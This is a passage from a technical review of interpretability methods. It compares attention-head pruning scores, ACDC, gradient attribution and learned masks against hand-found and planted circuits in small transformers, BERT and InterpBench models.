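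Kovaleva and colleagues found little connection between a head's importance and a recognisable attention pattern, while Voita and colleagues found a strong one. The paper also conjectures that the results differ because Kovaleva and colleagues measured importance with all the other heads fixed, whereas Voita and colleagues let the other heads adapt. It considers the second definition of importance more practical, because nobody trains a transformer to cope with the loss of one particular head. However, the first definition is the relevant one for determining what a fine-tuned model already depends on.

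### One head per feature

In Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, the data determine roughly how many heads a model should need. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal made from $F$ hidden directions, or *features*. The model has to return that vector. It consists of a single attention layer that averages the outputs of $H$ heads:

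$$\hat{y}(X) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{softmax}(X k_h)^\top X$$

The rows of $X$ are the input vectors, and $k_h$ is the direction that head $h$ learns to look for.

Sagitova and colleagues trained models with eight heads on data with four features and removed heads greedily, rescaling the output each time. Over five training runs, they could remove about four heads without a serious loss. They describe the number of removable heads as close to $H - F$, which leaves about one head per feature. This is plausible, but with eight heads and four features, the result fits equally well with a rule that half the heads are removable. Varying $H$ and $F$ separately would distinguish the two rules.

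Even if the count is right, a surviving head may not correspond to a single feature. With the standard softmax, heads tended to learn mixtures, such as the sum or difference of two features, but with a modified softmax that normalises all the heads together, they tended to learn one feature each. Removing more than $H - F$ heads did more damage with the modified softmax than with the standard one, and the damage varied more between runs.

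With the standard softmax, redundant heads in this model add noise to the average, because a head that finds no signal still has to attend to something. This is one way removing a head can improve performance, as Kovaleva and colleagues saw in BERT. But the model has no MLPs or residual path, and later components in a full transformer might filter out such noise.

### Scoring the methods against known circuits

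Researchers can also use known circuits to test the pruning methods themselves. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) compared three methods on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand: the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, a learned mask with a penalty on open gates, and their own method, ACDC. ACDC works backwards from the output and tries cutting each connection in turn, replacing its signal with the value from an altered prompt. It makes the cut permanent if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold.

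To use the gradient score with altered prompts, they replaced a component's output with the difference between its outputs on the normal prompt $x_i$ and the altered prompt $x_i'$:

$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(C(x_i) - C(x_i')\big)^\top \frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|$$

Here $F$ measures performance, and setting $C(x_i')$ to zero gives back the original form of the score. They graded each method by how well it ranked parts of the circuit above other parts, again measured by AUC. The parts were MLPs and the queries, keys and values of heads:

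| Task and replacement | Gradient score | Learned mask | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, altered prompt | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Larger number, altered prompt | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Python documentation, altered prompt | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Names, zeros | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Larger number, zeros | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Python documentation, zeros | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

The gradient score came last on all three tasks when ablation used altered prompts. When ablation used zeros, as in the BERT studies, it came first on two, but only because the other methods did worse. Values can fall well below 0.5 partly because Conmy and colleagues joined the measured points in the least favourable way. *CircuitKIT* (2026) likewise warns that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

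An AUC also measures only the quality of the ranking. A pruning map needs a cut-off too, and a poorly chosen one gives a bad map even when the ranking is good.

All three methods tended to miss heads that work against the right answer, because a search that rewards good performance tends to discard them. When Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, the gradient score and the learned mask could also find apparently successful subnetworks in control networks with reset weights, which suggests that these two methods are more likely than the third to find circuits that don't exist.

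Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference circuits, since people found these by hand and may have missed parts or included unnecessary ones. But the methods also give different results from one another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that on the names task, different combinations of method and performance measure find different sets of heads, none of which includes the whole circuit.

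### Planted circuits

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers with planted circuits to provide a more reliable ground truth. For most of them, they used a tool called Tracr to compile a short program into transformer weights. Most of those weights are zero, unlike in a normally trained model, so the researchers trained a second transformer to work in the same way. During training, they replaced some components' outputs with the outputs those components gave on other inputs. Replacements inside the planted circuit had to change the answer just as they did in the compiled model, and replacements outside it had to leave the answer unchanged.

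On the 16 test models, ACDC found the planted connections significantly better than learned masks over components. Plain gradient estimates, which use the slope at one point, did poorly. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the altered and normal activations made the gradient method about as good as ACDC. Learned masks over individual connections were close behind.

Plain gradients may have done poorly partly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They kept training until the models followed the planted circuit perfectly, and the gradients became very small. The confident version of the toy model with heads A, B and C had the same problem.

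Even when the circuit is known, which components matter depends on what replaces their outputs. When Gupta and colleagues replaced outputs with averages, components outside the planted circuit had no effect, but when they used zeros, some did. The training method allows these components to add a constant to the output, as head C does in the toy model.

These models are also much simpler than BERT, and each implements only one algorithm. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, makes the same point about the hand-crafted tasks. Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a minimum standard because they think a method that fails on such simple models won't give faithful results on large ones.

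*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) extends this benchmark to test whether a neural network can learn to recognise circuits. A network trained on 25 cases with known answers had a median AUC for connections of 0.946 on 16 other cases. A learned mask reached 0.950 without using any known answers. A small network computes this mask from the transformer's weights, and is trained until the masked transformer gives nearly the same output as the original. Learned masks can therefore do very well on planted circuits, although their quality depends on how they are trained.

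Tan and colleagues also show what is missing when each connection gets its own score. Suppose two connections lead into the same component, and altering them changes its input by $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$. For small changes, the effect of altering both differs from the sum of the separate effects by about

$$\Delta m_1^\top\, Q\, \Delta m_2$$

where $Q$ contains the second derivatives of the performance measure with respect to that input. Their network can take such interactions into account because it passes information between neighbouring connections. When they removed this ability, the median AUC fell only from 0.946 to 0.926, so on these small models most of the success didn't depend on it.
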